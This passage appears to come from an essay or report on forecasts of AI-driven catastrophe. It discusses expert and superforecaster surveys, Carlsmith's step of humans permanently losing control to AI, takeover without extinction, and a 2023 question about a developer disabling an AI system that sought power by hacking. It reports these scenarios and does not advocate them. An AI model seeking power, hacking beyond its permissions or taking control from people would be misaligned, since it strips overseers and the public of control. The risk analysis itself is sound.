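A trillion-dollar disaster could happen without meeting the forecasters' conditions. The accumulated losses come to about $1.4 billion a day, or $4.1 billion in three days, less than half the minimum for the second disaster. The embedded system's diversions would also fall short if they were spread over two years. The single attack is easily large enough, but it would count as an escalation only if a smaller disaster had come first. None of the three is administrative disempowerment as described, since the attack lasts only days and the other two don't keep people from voting,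 traveling or going online.

Both studies also covered a different outcome from Carlsmith's fifth step. They were about extinction or near-extinction, while his step is about humans permanently losing control, which they could survive. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures where AI takes over without soon killing everyone, and tentatively put the chance of a takeover without extinction at 10%. If permanent, such a takeover would be disempowerment in Carlsmith's terms but not a catastrophe under the study's definition.

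Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would have at least as much power relative to humans as humans have relative to other species. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was only 25%, so many of its members evidently expected humans to lose most of their power but survive, though some may have had a pleasant version of that future in mind.

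Another question in *Conditional Trees* comes closest to describing a failure to correct. In its scenario, AI systems have killed more than a million people by 2050 without any human intending it, and experts then judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. On average, seven superforecasters gave this scenario a 6% chance and thought it would make extinction 23 times as likely, though one strong opinion again raised the average.

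That 6% is the chance that the deaths occur and the response is poor, so it is consistent with either pessimism or fair confidence about correction. If the forecasters thought the deaths were 10% likely, they expected a poor response in 60% of those cases, but if they thought the deaths were 30% likely, they expected one in only 20%.

### Forecasts from 2026

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The respondents came from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In one question, they estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the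 public.

Both the experts and the superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. For the experts, this works out to an overall chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. They most often had infrastructure errors and cyberattacks in mind. An AI system that killed 50 people by mistake would count, so the figures don't measure how likely misaligned power-seeking is.

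The survey includes forecasts of a global catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, conditional on how fast AI improves. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress through 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In their written explanations, forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before deaths reached that level. This disagreement affected their forecasts, but the survey has no separate figure for the likelihood of such correction.

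Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. The accumulated losses, at $500 billion a year worldwide, would still be about seven times that. But if reported losses more than triple anyway, officials could easily attribute a further rise to the same trend.

The experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Such a forecast can easily leave out the kind of restriction that governments actually impose. For example, the US export-control order on Anthropic's models, which came two days after the survey closed, didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

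All of these forecasts came before the public learned of the 2026 break-ins. The latest survey came only a few weeks before. Some of the break-ins had already happened at the time of that survey, but almost nobody knew about them.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Small probabilities would be hard to estimate even if the question were perfectly worded. Ezra Karger, who worked on both 2023 studies, said in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

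The format of a question can greatly change a forecaster's answer. One skeptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, but got a result about a hundredth as large when working through a series of questions taken from Carlsmith. The skeptic then halved the original estimate, which was still about 50 times the other result.

Small groups also make the averages unstable. Seven of the superforecasters from *Conditional Trees* answered a follow-up survey between February and May 2024. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%, nearly four times the group's average the previous July. Five of the seven hadn't changed their minds, and most of the increase came from one person who had gone from 1% to 4.2%.

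In 2023, the concerned group thought it 30% likely that by 2030 a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive AI systems after the system had sought power, for example by hacking. Their median estimate of existential risk was 30% if this happened and 18% if it didn't. OpenAI's training pause in September comes close, though a pause is milder than disabling a system. If the participants now think the event has happened, asking them for new estimates would show whether they became as worried as they had predicted.

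Forecasters could also estimate separately how likely governments would be to impose strict limits after a trillion-dollar disaster and how likely disempowerment would be with and without those limits. Teams did something similar at a 2023 workshop held by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. They estimated how likely a policy such as limits on computing power would be with and without a warning shot, and how likely more dangerous developments would be with and without such policies.
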